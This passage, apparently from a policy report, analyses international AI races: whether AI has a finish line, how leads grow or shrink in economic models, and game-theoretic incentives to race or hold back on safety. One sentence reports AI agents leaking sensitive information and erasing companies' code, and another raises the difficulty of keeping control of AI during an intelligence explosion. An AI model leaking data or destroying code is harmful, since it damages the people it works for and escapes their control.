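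The exchange supports Ding's view more than Alexander's. Karl Benz had built his car in Germany, but that early start did not give the German army enough trucks. Wide adoption did affect military power, so a technology with no finish line can still help decide a war. This counts against Alexander's claim that cars did not change the balance of power.

### Several races at once

If adoption matters so much, the question of who is ahead in AI has more than one answer. Chan describes three races that Chinese developers are running. The first is for efficiency. US export controls limit these developers' access to advanced chips, and they have much less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese laboratories therefore design models that activate only some of their parts at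 a time, and compress models by storing their numbers less precisely.

The second race is for users. Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Despite Chinese models' popularity with developers, American companies still earn far more directly from their models.

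The third race is to put AI into physical machines. In *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025) report that Beijing believes true dominance in AI will come from systems that can act on their own in the physical world. According to Chan, the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and China's existing suppliers of batteries, sensors and electric vehicles should help it make more. He adds that the American companies Waymo and Tesla are widely thought to lead in self-driving cars.

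China's choices don't necessarily reflect a belief that AI has no finish line. *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan's earlier commentary for Brookings, attributes them to industry constraints as well as Beijing's priorities. A company that cannot get enough chips for the race to AGI has good reason to compete on price, whether or not AGI would be decisive. DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about building AGI, and Chan likens China's drive to make its own chips to the Manhattan Project. If that drive succeeds, some Chinese developers may join the race to AGI that they now appear to be avoiding.

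Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, uses a division into five races that he credits to earlier work by Kahl and Mitre and by Predd:

- developing AGI;
- adopting AI across the national economy;
- dominating the global AI ecosystem, meaning the technology that other countries build on;
- using AI for military and intelligence purposes;
- avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

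A country can lead in one of these and trail in another. Chan thinks the United States clearly leads in overall model performance, while The Cipher Brief says China is probably ahead in spreading AI through its economy.

Jackson allows that the race to AGI could have a finish line. Following Ding, he describes a sprint to a point where the value of AI jumps, and then a marathon of adoption. The winner of the sprint receives benefits over many years rather than all at once, and continuing harms come with them. AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and erased companies' code. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI, in which only one in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. He expects such accidents to become normal, because firms are adding unpredictable software to systems that are already too complex for anyone to foresee every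 failure.

In a hypothetical case, advanced AI is worth 10 a year to any country that has it. The leader adopts it at once and loses 4 a year to accidents and misuse, for a net gain of 6. A more careful follower starts two years later and loses only 2 a year, for a net gain of 8. Eight years after the leader adopts it, each has gained 48 in total, and the follower then moves ahead. With equal losses the follower would never catch up, so Jackson's argument depends on some countries managing risk better than others. It also depends on the leader not using its two-year head start to stop the follower from starting.

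### When AI does the research

Unlike electricity, AI might do the work of the people who improve it. If it does, past technologies could be a poor guide to its speed. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this doesn't make AI continuous with earlier technologies, because a sudden change could still follow a slow start.

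The adoption side's best answer is that research is only one step on the way to power. Suppose a new medicine takes ten years to reach most patients, with two years in the laboratory and eight in trials, approval, manufacturing and training. AI that made the laboratory work ten times faster would cut the total to 8.2 years. Even if the laboratory work took no time, patients would still wait eight years. Weapons face similar delays.

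A second answer is that rivals may not be far behind when the change comes. Before anyone builds an AI that can replace every researcher, someone will probably build one that can replace most of them, and it could be nearly as useful. The world would already be changing quickly, with several countries taking part, before the first true AGI appeared. Most technologies have developed this way, although nuclear weapons are a large exception.

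Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead grant, for the sake of argument, that an intelligence explosion is likely. They point out that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the AI, and that an explosion would make this harder. This is a reason to doubt that a state would win, but not to think the race would be gradual.

The argument about bottlenecks also has a weakness, because AI could help remove the bottlenecks. A sufficiently capable AI might redesign a factory and train its staff, which an electric motor could not do. New firms staffed mostly by AI would have few old habits to change. A government that feared defeat could also waive many of the rules that slow adoption in peacetime. AI might shorten the eight years in the example considerably, though some delays would remain because patients take time to respond to a drug and robots take time to build.

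The bottlenecks also differ greatly between uses. Reorganising a hospital system requires thousands of people to cooperate, many of whom have reasons to go slowly. A cyberattack needs no cooperation from its victims, so a laboratory could go from discovery to use in days. If AI has a threshold that wide adoption cannot offset, it is more likely to be in hacking than in manufacturing or medicine.

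## The view that gradual growth can still end in lasting dominance

Gradual progress can be fast, and it can widen the gap between rivals. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares progress in AI to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. He was discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. A state with a slight lead at the start of those three years might have a large lead by the end.

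### How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

Suppose AI capability grows without sudden jumps, and one state is four months ahead of another. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the same lead amounts to four doublings, and the leader's AI is 16 times as capable.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, granted Paul Christiano's prediction that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. But he argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, he thought the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a three-year lead should be enough when progress is ten times faster, and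 a lead of about four months when it is 100 times faster. He gave at least a 30 percent chance that one AI project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage in such a future.

In Kokotajlo's model, each project can use every public idea plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets is ahead even if its rivals together discover more. He expected research to go much faster while spies and leaks spread ideas at roughly their present pace. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

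A few months after making this argument, Kokotajlo realised that it had a serious flaw, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a year, the leader is three years ahead. If public research speeds up until the follower gains 100 ideas a year, those 30 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

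The same mistake is easy to make with doublings. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's rises from 2 to 16 only if the follower stays four months behind while progress accelerates. This happens if each state's own AI speeds up its progress, because the follower then goes through the same stages four months later. Kokotajlo compares it to two identical cars that join a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. But if public research speeds up both states at once, the follower stays one doubling behind. Once capability doubles every month, the lead has shrunk from four months to one, and the leader's AI is still only twice as capable.

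The value of a lead therefore depends on how much of the research is secret. Kokotajlo still thinks that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive strategic advantage.

### When a lead feeds itself

A lead may also grow because being ahead brings in money and experience, which the leader can use to get further ahead. This reinforcement widens the gap while diffusion narrows it, so a fairly small difference in reinforcement can determine whether the follower catches up. Suppose diffusion narrows the gap between two states by 15 percent a year. If reinforcement widens it by 10 percent a year, the gap shrinks by 5 percent a year overall and halves in about 13.5 years. If reinforcement widens it by 20 percent, the gap grows by 5 percent a year and doubles in about 14 years.

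Sytsma builds this contest into a model of two economies, a leader and a follower, with four gaps between them:

- technology, meaning how good each side's AI is;
- deployment, meaning how much work each side's AI does;
- hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and energy available to run it;
- capital, meaning all other productive assets, such as factories.

He measures each gap in logarithms, so when a gap doubles, the ratio between the two sides is squared. A twofold lead becomes fourfold after one doubling and sixteenfold after two. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps.

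The gaps affect one another. Better technology makes it worthwhile to deploy AI more widely, and wider deployment produces experience that improves the technology. Higher income pays for more hardware. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, its deployment slows.

The leader begins with a temporary head start. Once that has faded, and if hardware is plentiful, two equations determine whether the lead lasts:

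Yearly change in technology gap = *a* × technology gap + *b* × deployment gap

Yearly change in deployment gap = *c* × technology gap + *d* × deployment gap

*a* and *d* describe how each gap changes by itself, and each is negative if diffusion narrows that gap. The strength of the feedback is *b* for learning from deployment and *c* for the effect of better technology on deployment. Both gaps eventually disappear if *a* + *d* < 0 and *ad* > *bc*. Otherwise the lead grows.

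For example, suppose each gap would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own, so that *a* × *d* is 0.04. If *b* and *c* are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, doubling about every seven years if the two gaps start out equal. Diffusion is equally strong in both cases. Sytsma calls the second case a development flywheel, and it does not require AI to improve itself.

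The model has four cases, depending on whether the leader has enough hardware and how quickly investment responds to higher productivity.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Capital adjusts quickly** | The lead grows if the condition above fails | The lead can grow if income pays for new hardware fast enough |
| **Capital adjusts slowly** | The same condition applies, but the income gap opens more slowly | Technology, hardware and capital jointly decide the outcome |

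A hardware shortage slows the leader at first but can later protect the lead, because the richer side can afford to build more. Suppose the technology and hardware gaps would each shrink by 20 percent a year on their own, and capital adjusts quickly. At the highest reinvestment rate Sytsma considers, which he likens to spending 10 percent of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, the lead grows if learning from deployment, which he allows to range from 0 to 1, is above 0.2. At a tenth of that reinvestment rate, learning would have to be above 3.8, well outside that range. With diffusion this strong, achieving dominance through hardware requires close to wartime spending.

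### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and simulated 20 years of competition. He ran 4,000 simulations, split evenly among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and between fast and slow capital. He labels a run "DEA-100" if the lead is self-reinforcing and the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years. If their incomes start out equal, the leader's has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

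| Length of head start | DEA-100, fast capital | DEA-100, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The follower was on course to catch up in 20 to 24 percent of runs, however long the head start was. A longer head start made growing leads larger but not more common. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold by year 20, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, because the gap would keep widening if nothing changed. But a country that is 30 percent richer after 20 years does not dominate its rival, which still has plenty of time to respond.

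About half of all runs reached a hundredfold gap, but that share depends on the growth rates Sytsma assumed, so it should not be read as the real chance. He let the technology gap's own growth rate fall anywhere from −30 to +50 percent a year, with every value equally likely, so the gap was self-reinforcing in about 62.5 percent of runs even before any other feedback was included. He calls this an intelligence explosion, and such runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. About 78 percent of runs with an intelligence explosion reached that gap, compared with about 5 percent of runs without one. Someone who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 25 percent and otherwise accepted the model would expect a hundredfold gap in just under a quarter of cases.

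The upper limit of 50 percent is also a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times faster, that half of this progress matters for technology as a whole, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading to its rival. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 21 percent.

The other 82 runs, only 2 percent of all the model's runs, are the best evidence for the view that dominance does not require AI to speed up its own improvement. In 80 of them, the leader won by turning income into hardware. The development flywheel produced dominance in only two, because a leader that deploys AI widely soon runs short of hardware. These slower routes took a median of about 14.5 years to produce a hundredfold gap, compared with about 10 years for an intelligence explosion, which took only three in some runs.

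The growth rates are much higher than those in more conventional work. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) uses a calibrated RAND growth model in which embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If one country kept that advantage over another for 20 years, its wealth relative to its rival's would roughly double. That would be an important change, but far smaller than a hundredfold one.

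### Acting before the gap widens

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do by taking the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, going back to when the leader was five times richer, and changing the numbers to represent a policy. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's computing power and supply chains, which slows its research and deployment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

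Strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the runs without an intelligence explosion but only 12 percent of the runs with one. Strong containment prevented it in 19 percent of the runs without an explosion and under 1 percent of the runs with one. Both policies did poorly against an intelligence explosion partly because even strong denial lowers the technology gap's growth rate by only six percentage points. A gap growing by 25 percent a year would still grow by 19 percent.

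The same policy has less effect if it comes later. Suppose the income gap, measured in logarithms, grows by 20 percent a year, and a policy can halve that rate. If the follower acts when the leader is twice as rich, a hundredfold gap takes about 20 years to arrive instead of about 10. If the follower waits until the leader is five times as rich, it takes about 11 years instead of about 6. Waiting cuts the delay from over nine years to about five.

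Sytsma concludes that a weak policy applied early works better than a strong one applied late. His simulations support this more strongly when there is an intelligence explosion. In that case, strong denial prevented about a quarter of hundredfold gaps if it began early, but was much less effective if it began slightly later. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points. Strength also mattered a lot. When the follower acted at a fivefold gap, using strong denial instead of weak raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent.

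### Two assumptions that could change the result

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, meaning that AI can do every job and an economy can expand its workforce by running more AI. Sytsma checks this assumption with a formula in which people and AI replace each other less easily, and finds that a decisive economic advantage is still possible, but that the result depends on how easily one can replace the other.

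Suppose the leader has AI equivalent to 100 workers for each human worker, and the follower has 10. With perfect substitution, the leader has about nine times as much effective labour (101 against 11). The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. At an elasticity of 2, where AI replaces people fairly easily, Sytsma's formula still gives the leader a sevenfold advantage. At 0.5, where AI needs people to work with it, the advantage falls to 9 percent because both countries have more AI than their people can use. The leader could still be far ahead because its technology is better, but not because it has more AI workers. A few tasks that only humans can do might therefore matter more than a large lead in computing power.

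The model also assumes that the strength of each feedback stays constant, however large the gap becomes. But diffusion might speed up as the follower falls further behind, since there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that this would make the lead level off, though he expects the gap to be very large by then.

The lead could level off at a modest size. In the earlier example, reinforcement widens the gap by 20 percent a year and diffusion narrows it by 15 percent. If diffusion becomes one percentage point stronger each time the leader's advantage is multiplied by 2.7, which is one unit on the logarithmic scale, the lead stops growing when the leader is about 150 times richer, which is dominance. If diffusion becomes five points stronger each time, the lead stops growing at 2.7 times, which is smaller than many income gaps between countries today. Feedback could also strengthen over time,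 for instance if better AI learns more from each use, making the lead grow faster than the model predicts.

### Could one country outgrow everyone else?

Sytsma's model has only two sides, but a real leader would face the rest of the world. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson considers whether a leading country could win on economic growth alone. Countries now grow roughly exponentially, so if two grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. AGI that can also do physical work might change this. A country could use its output to make more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to make still more workers. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy grew. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

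If growth rates did rise in this way, the larger of two economies would pull further ahead even if both countries had the same technology. Suppose country A's economy is twice the size of country B's, and each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, starting at 4 percent a year for A and 2 percent for B. A's economy would be six times as large as B's after 20 years and 26 times as large after 24. A year later, the formula makes A's economy infinite, so it can only describe a limited period.

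Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest, because countries that trade with one another tend to grow as a single economy would. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce more than that. He thinks the United States alone could plausibly do so by leading in AI, much as Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution.

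A leader with more than half of world output would still depend on others. No country performs every step in the chip supply chain, and a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson thinks a leader could accept this loss if its economy would soon be doubling at least once a year. It could also separate from its trading partners gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms.

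Davidson considers the spread of AI to other countries a more serious obstacle. AI is most valuable when it has workers, factories and raw materials to direct, and most of these are outside the United States. American companies would therefore compete to sell AI to a German manufacturer, for example, which would use it to build advanced robots in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block sales that made its own companies richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

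Kokotajlo thinks much less effort would be needed. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a LessWrong discussion of Davidson's analysis, he argued that even if AI designs new products 100 times faster, people will take about as long as ever to copy them, so each product would be obsolete by the time they had copied it. Davidson answered that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing because copiers start with more clues.

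Whether followers can catch up depends on how good their AI is. Davidson estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times more researchers who think four times faster and are much smarter. He accepted that Germany might then be unable to copy American products in time, even with help from Chinese AI. But he expected the followers to get equally good AI once the explosion levelled off, and thought they could still catch up if factories and robots took years to multiply. Kokotajlo expects the leader to have most of the world's useful industry by then. So they disagree largely about how fast machines can build more machines.

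Whether one company could outgrow the world depends on the same question. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of factories and robots, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If its machines doubled in number every month, it would pass the rest of the world in nine months. He had estimated a doubling time of about a year just after AGI, and at that rate it would need nearly nine years. He later found this outcome more plausible, because the company's AI would have improved a lot by the end of the intelligence explosion, but he would still bet against it.

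A country that outgrew all others might still lose its lead eventually, because once it had discovered nearly everything there was to discover, others could catch up by copying. Davidson suggests that it could make its lead permanent by taking resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But if countries took these resources in proportion to the size of their economies, expanding into space would only preserve an existing lead.

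In the same discussion, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment raised an objection about nuclear weapons similar to Fearon's. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States cannot dominate either country. Davidson replied that a country with such a large economic lead would also gain a technological lead, which it could probably use at some point to remove its rivals' ability to retaliate. If so, gradual growth produces a decisive strategic advantage only by enabling the leader to cross a military threshold.

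## How a threshold changes the incentives to race or hold back

A state that thinks it can cross a threshold first, or fears that its rival will, has more reason to hurry. The strength of this incentive depends on how much winning is worth and how reliably extra effort leads to victory. Economists often study these two factors with Gordon Tullock's model, in which rivals spend money to improve their chances of winning a single prize.

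### What each state spends to win

Suppose two states compete for a prize worth *V*. If one spends *a* and the other spends *b*, the first state's chance of winning is

*a*ᵐ / (*a*ᵐ + *b*ᵐ)

where *m* measures how strongly effort decides the winner. A state that spends twice as much as its rival wins 59 percent of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67 percent if *m* is 1 and 80 percent if *m* is 2.

Each state keeps spending until one more dollar would add less than a dollar to its expected winnings. If both spend the same amount *e*, an extra dollar raises a state's chance of winning by about *m*/(4*e*), which is worth *mV*/(4*e*). That equals one dollar when *e* = *mV*/4. For a prize of 100, this gives:

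| *m* | Each state spends | Both together spend | Each state's expected gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Each state has an even chance of winning in every row, so the higher spending improves neither state's odds. When *m* is 2, their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above 2, the formula no longer gives an equilibrium, because a state that spent that much would expect a net loss and would do better to spend nothing.

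The prize here is the difference between coming first and second. In the report's first example, the prize was 10 in the gradual race and 100 in the threshold race, so with *m* at 1, each state would spend 2.5 in the gradual race and 25 in the threshold race. A threshold can raise the prize without raising *m*. If nobody knows which line of research leads to AGI, the prize could be enormous, but who wins could still depend largely on luck. If the route is clear and only the first to finish gets anything, both the prize and *m* are high. Going from a prize of 10 with *m* at 0.5 to a prize of 100 with *m* at 2 would raise each state's spending from 1.25 to 50.

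The only harm from racing in this model is wasted money. Some of that money might not be wasted, since the losers' research can still be useful. The more serious worry about AI is that haste could cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

### When shared danger is enough to stop a race

Abraham and colleagues replace spending with a choice between two speeds. Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI and receives *A*, while the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss *c* from dangers such as an uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction or a war between great powers.

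If its rival keeps to the baseline, a country that does the same can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. By accelerating, it could expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Accelerating is therefore better when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the extra chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first. If the rival accelerates, the country incurs *c* whether or not it accelerates too, so *c* doesn't affect the choice and accelerating is always better.

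Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and being first is worth 80 more than being second, so the left side is 16. The table shows what a country can expect when the shared cost is below or above 16.

| | *c* = 10 | *c* = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 54 |
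| Its rival accelerates alone | 34 | 22 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 38 |

When the cost is 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and get 50 each, though they would get 60 each if both held back. When the cost is 22, it is a coordination game with two equilibria. Both countries can hold back, because accelerating alone would cut a country's payoff from 60 to 54, or both can accelerate, because holding back alone would cut it from 38 to 22.

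A threshold makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely by raising *A* − *B*. With *x* still at 0.3, a race that gives the winner 55 and the loser 45 is a prisoner's dilemma only if the shared cost is below 2. If the winner gets 100 and the loser gets 0, the race is a prisoner's dilemma at any shared cost below 20. If the second mover did better than the first, as in Jackson's case of a follower that manages risk well, neither country would have a reason to accelerate.

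In the coordination game, a country has to judge how likely its rival is to hold back. With these payoffs, restraint is the better choice if that probability is greater than 16/*c*, which is about 73 percent when *c* is 22 and 16 percent when *c* is 100. Restraint therefore requires less trust when acceleration is more dangerous. Abraham and colleagues conclude that countries need ways to verify each other's behaviour, because in all their games a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

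That conclusion depends on *c* being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption they acknowledge could be wrong. Suppose one accelerating country caused a shared cost of 10 but two caused a cost of 30. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 34 by holding back and 30 by accelerating too. Each would want to accelerate only if the other did not, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A country could then gain by convincing its rival that it would never slow down.

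### What changes while AGI has not arrived

The analysis so far has assumed that AI earns nothing until AGI arrives. Even people who believe in a threshold expect AI to earn a lot of money before then, so Abraham and colleagues also divide the race into rounds. If AGI does not arrive in a round, which has probability *p*, both countries collect an interim return and play again. A country gets *C* per round if both keep to the baseline and *F* per round if it accelerates alone. On average, there are *p*/(1 − *p*) rounds without AGI before it arrives, which is 19 if *p* is 0.95 and 1.5 if *p* is 0.6.

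If each country picks one pace and sticks to it, restraint by both is an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*

The right side is what a country gives up in each round by accelerating alone. The left side is its gain from having accelerated, which comes when AGI arrives, divided by the expected number of rounds before then.

With *c* at 10, the gain when AGI arrives is 6. For restraint to be stable, its payoff per round must exceed that of acceleration by about 0.32 if *p* is 0.95, and by 4 if *p* is 0.6. Restraint might have the higher payoff before AGI arrives if, for example, well-tested AI had fewer expensive failures, but the difference would have to be much larger when AGI is close.

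Now suppose that *c* is 22 and that accelerating pays 1 more per round than restraint, so *C* − *F* is −1. A country that accelerates alone then loses 6 when AGI arrives. If *p* is 0.95, it can expect 19 rounds of extra returns, which outweigh the loss, so restraint fails. If *p* is 0.6, it can expect only 1.5 such rounds, so restraint holds.

A nearer threshold therefore favours acceleration if the advantage of being first outweighs the shared danger, and restraint if the danger is greater. Abraham and colleagues write that cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, but this is true only when the advantage of being first outweighs the danger. When the danger is greater, a long wait makes restraint harder, because ordinary profits from faster development have more time to add up. Those profits can lead developers to race even when the advantage of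 being first would not justify the danger.

These calculations compare races with different fixed values of *p*, so they don't cover changes within one race as AGI approaches. A government that expected *p* to fall might act years in advance. In the model, accelerating also affects who builds AGI but not when. If accelerating brought AGI sooner, it would also cut short the interim returns.

### Punishing a country that cheats

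Countries can also respond to what their rivals have done. In another version of the model, both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger.

In the prisoner's dilemma with *c* at 10 and no interim returns, a country that secretly accelerates gets 66 instead of 60 if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Otherwise, both countries race and the cheating country gets 50. If the rival responds after one round, cheating doesn't pay as long as *p* is greater than 0.375. So the threat of a race can sustain restraint even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma.

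The threat deters cheating only if the rival discovers it in time. With *p* at 0.95, cheating would not benefit a country even if the rival took 19 rounds to discover it. With *p* at 0.6, the rival would have to discover it within one round. Inspections that are fast enough while AGI is distant could therefore be far too slow when it is near. If both countries knew which round would be the last, the threat would be useless in that round, because there would be no later round to carry it out in.

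### Why it can be dangerous to know who is ahead

Inspections might also reveal how far each country has got. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, the risk of disaster can rise when competitors learn about each other's capabilities. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager generalise that model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (2023) and find that the effect appears only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory nearly certain.

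In their version, each state has a fixed research capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance in the race is its capability minus its safety, so being more cautious slows it down. The winner builds the technology, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both states, and a state whose rival builds the technology safely gets 1 − η. They call η (eta) enmity. Enmity is high if the states are bitter rivals or if losing the race would leave a state very insecure, as in a threshold race.

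A decisiveness parameter, *m*, determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. Its values are not comparable with those of *m* in Tullock's contest, because here *m* applies to the difference between the states' performances rather than the ratio of their spending. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 percent chance of winning if *m* is 5 and an 88 percent chance if *m* is 20. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, *m* is in effect infinite, so any lead guarantees a win.

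Suppose *m* is infinite, η is 0.9, and both states know that one is ahead by 0.09 in capability. The laggard gets almost nothing from losing, so it will accept almost any risk to win. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1, which means a 90 percent chance of disaster. The laggard could then catch up only by cutting its own safety to 0.01, which would gain it nothing. With a lead of 0.45, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.5, and with a lead of 0.9 it could be perfectly safe.

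The leader could also be safer if the loser's payoff were closer to the winner's. In a race that pays the winner 55 and the loser 45, η is about 0.18, and a lead of 0.09 is enough for a safety level of about 0.5.

If each state knows only its own capability, it can't tell whether its rival is close behind. Strong states expect to win, so they can be careful. Weak states cut safety, but if the better performer always wins, a weak state can win only against another weak state. When all capabilities within a range are equally likely, there is a 1 percent chance that both states are in the lowest tenth of the range and a 19 percent chance that their capabilities differ by less than a tenth of the range.

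Close races are therefore far more common than races between two weak states, which is why public capabilities can be more dangerous than private ones. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, η is 0.9 and *m* is infinite, the formulas in Emery-Xu and colleagues imply a 27 percent chance of disaster when capabilities are public and a 13 percent chance when they are private.

A lower *m* makes luck more important, and a state gains less by cutting safety. When capabilities are public, closely matched states realise this and quickly become more careful. When capabilities are private, each state expects a sizeable gap between itself and its rival, so a modest fall in *m* barely changes its chances of winning and it hardly adjusts. Meanwhile, weak and reckless states begin to win more often. In a simulation with capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and η at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than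 private information when *m* is above 6 and less dangerous when *m* is below 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects in the Cold War. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind, and President Eisenhower sped up a programme he had treated as a low priority. With long-range missiles, ignorance encouraged haste. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of them as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961, the United States learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4. The missile example is weaker than it looks, because the United States had produced more than 1,000 by 1965, most of them after it learned that it was ahead.

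A race may become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the British and American governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and American spending on the bomb rose sharply. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would be safer early in the race than near the end.

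This is a reason to design inspections that show whether a state is keeping to a limit without showing exactly how advanced it is. It is not an argument against inspections in general, because the states in the model cannot make agreements. The danger is also greater if the loser's system can cause a disaster, because each state's own caution then protects it less, and it has less reason to be cautious.

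### The "suicide region"

In Abraham and colleagues' model, a large enough shared loss can stop a race, but Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no shared loss, however large, can stop a race already under way.

The first state to deploy AGI pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π (the Greek letter pi), the AGI is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. On average, the two states get:

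Leader's payoff = (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower's payoff = *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state deploys if it would rather be the leader than the follower. The term (1 − π)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so the state deploys when *V* is greater than *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

Suppose *V* is 100, *I* is 10, π is 0.5 and the follower gets none of the value. If *D* is 200, the leader can expect −60 and the follower −100. If *D* is 2,000, they can expect −960 and −1,000. Leading is better by 40 in both cases, so a state prefers to lead.

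With these numbers, a state deploys as soon as *V* exceeds 20. But deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* exceeds 220 when *D* is 200, or 2,020 when *D* is 2,000. Tan calls the range between 20 and this higher value the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the *V* needed to justify deployment but not the *V* that triggers it.

The probability of disaster has some effect, because an AGI that fails earns nothing. If π fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the value that triggers deployment would rise from 20 to 40. But Tan expects even a limited AI disaster to change the race little, since the winner would still take everything.

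In a more gradual race, where the follower got 45 percent of the value, the trigger would rise from 20 to 200, and a state with *V* at 100 would rather follow than lead. Tan therefore recommends treaties that share the winnings, although the loser would have to trust a dominant winner to keep paying. Tan also proposes that developers deposit money that they would lose if they deployed an AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice *D* to make a state as cautious as it should be, because the disaster strikes both states. Tan admits that nobody could afford this, but a smaller deposit would still help a little.

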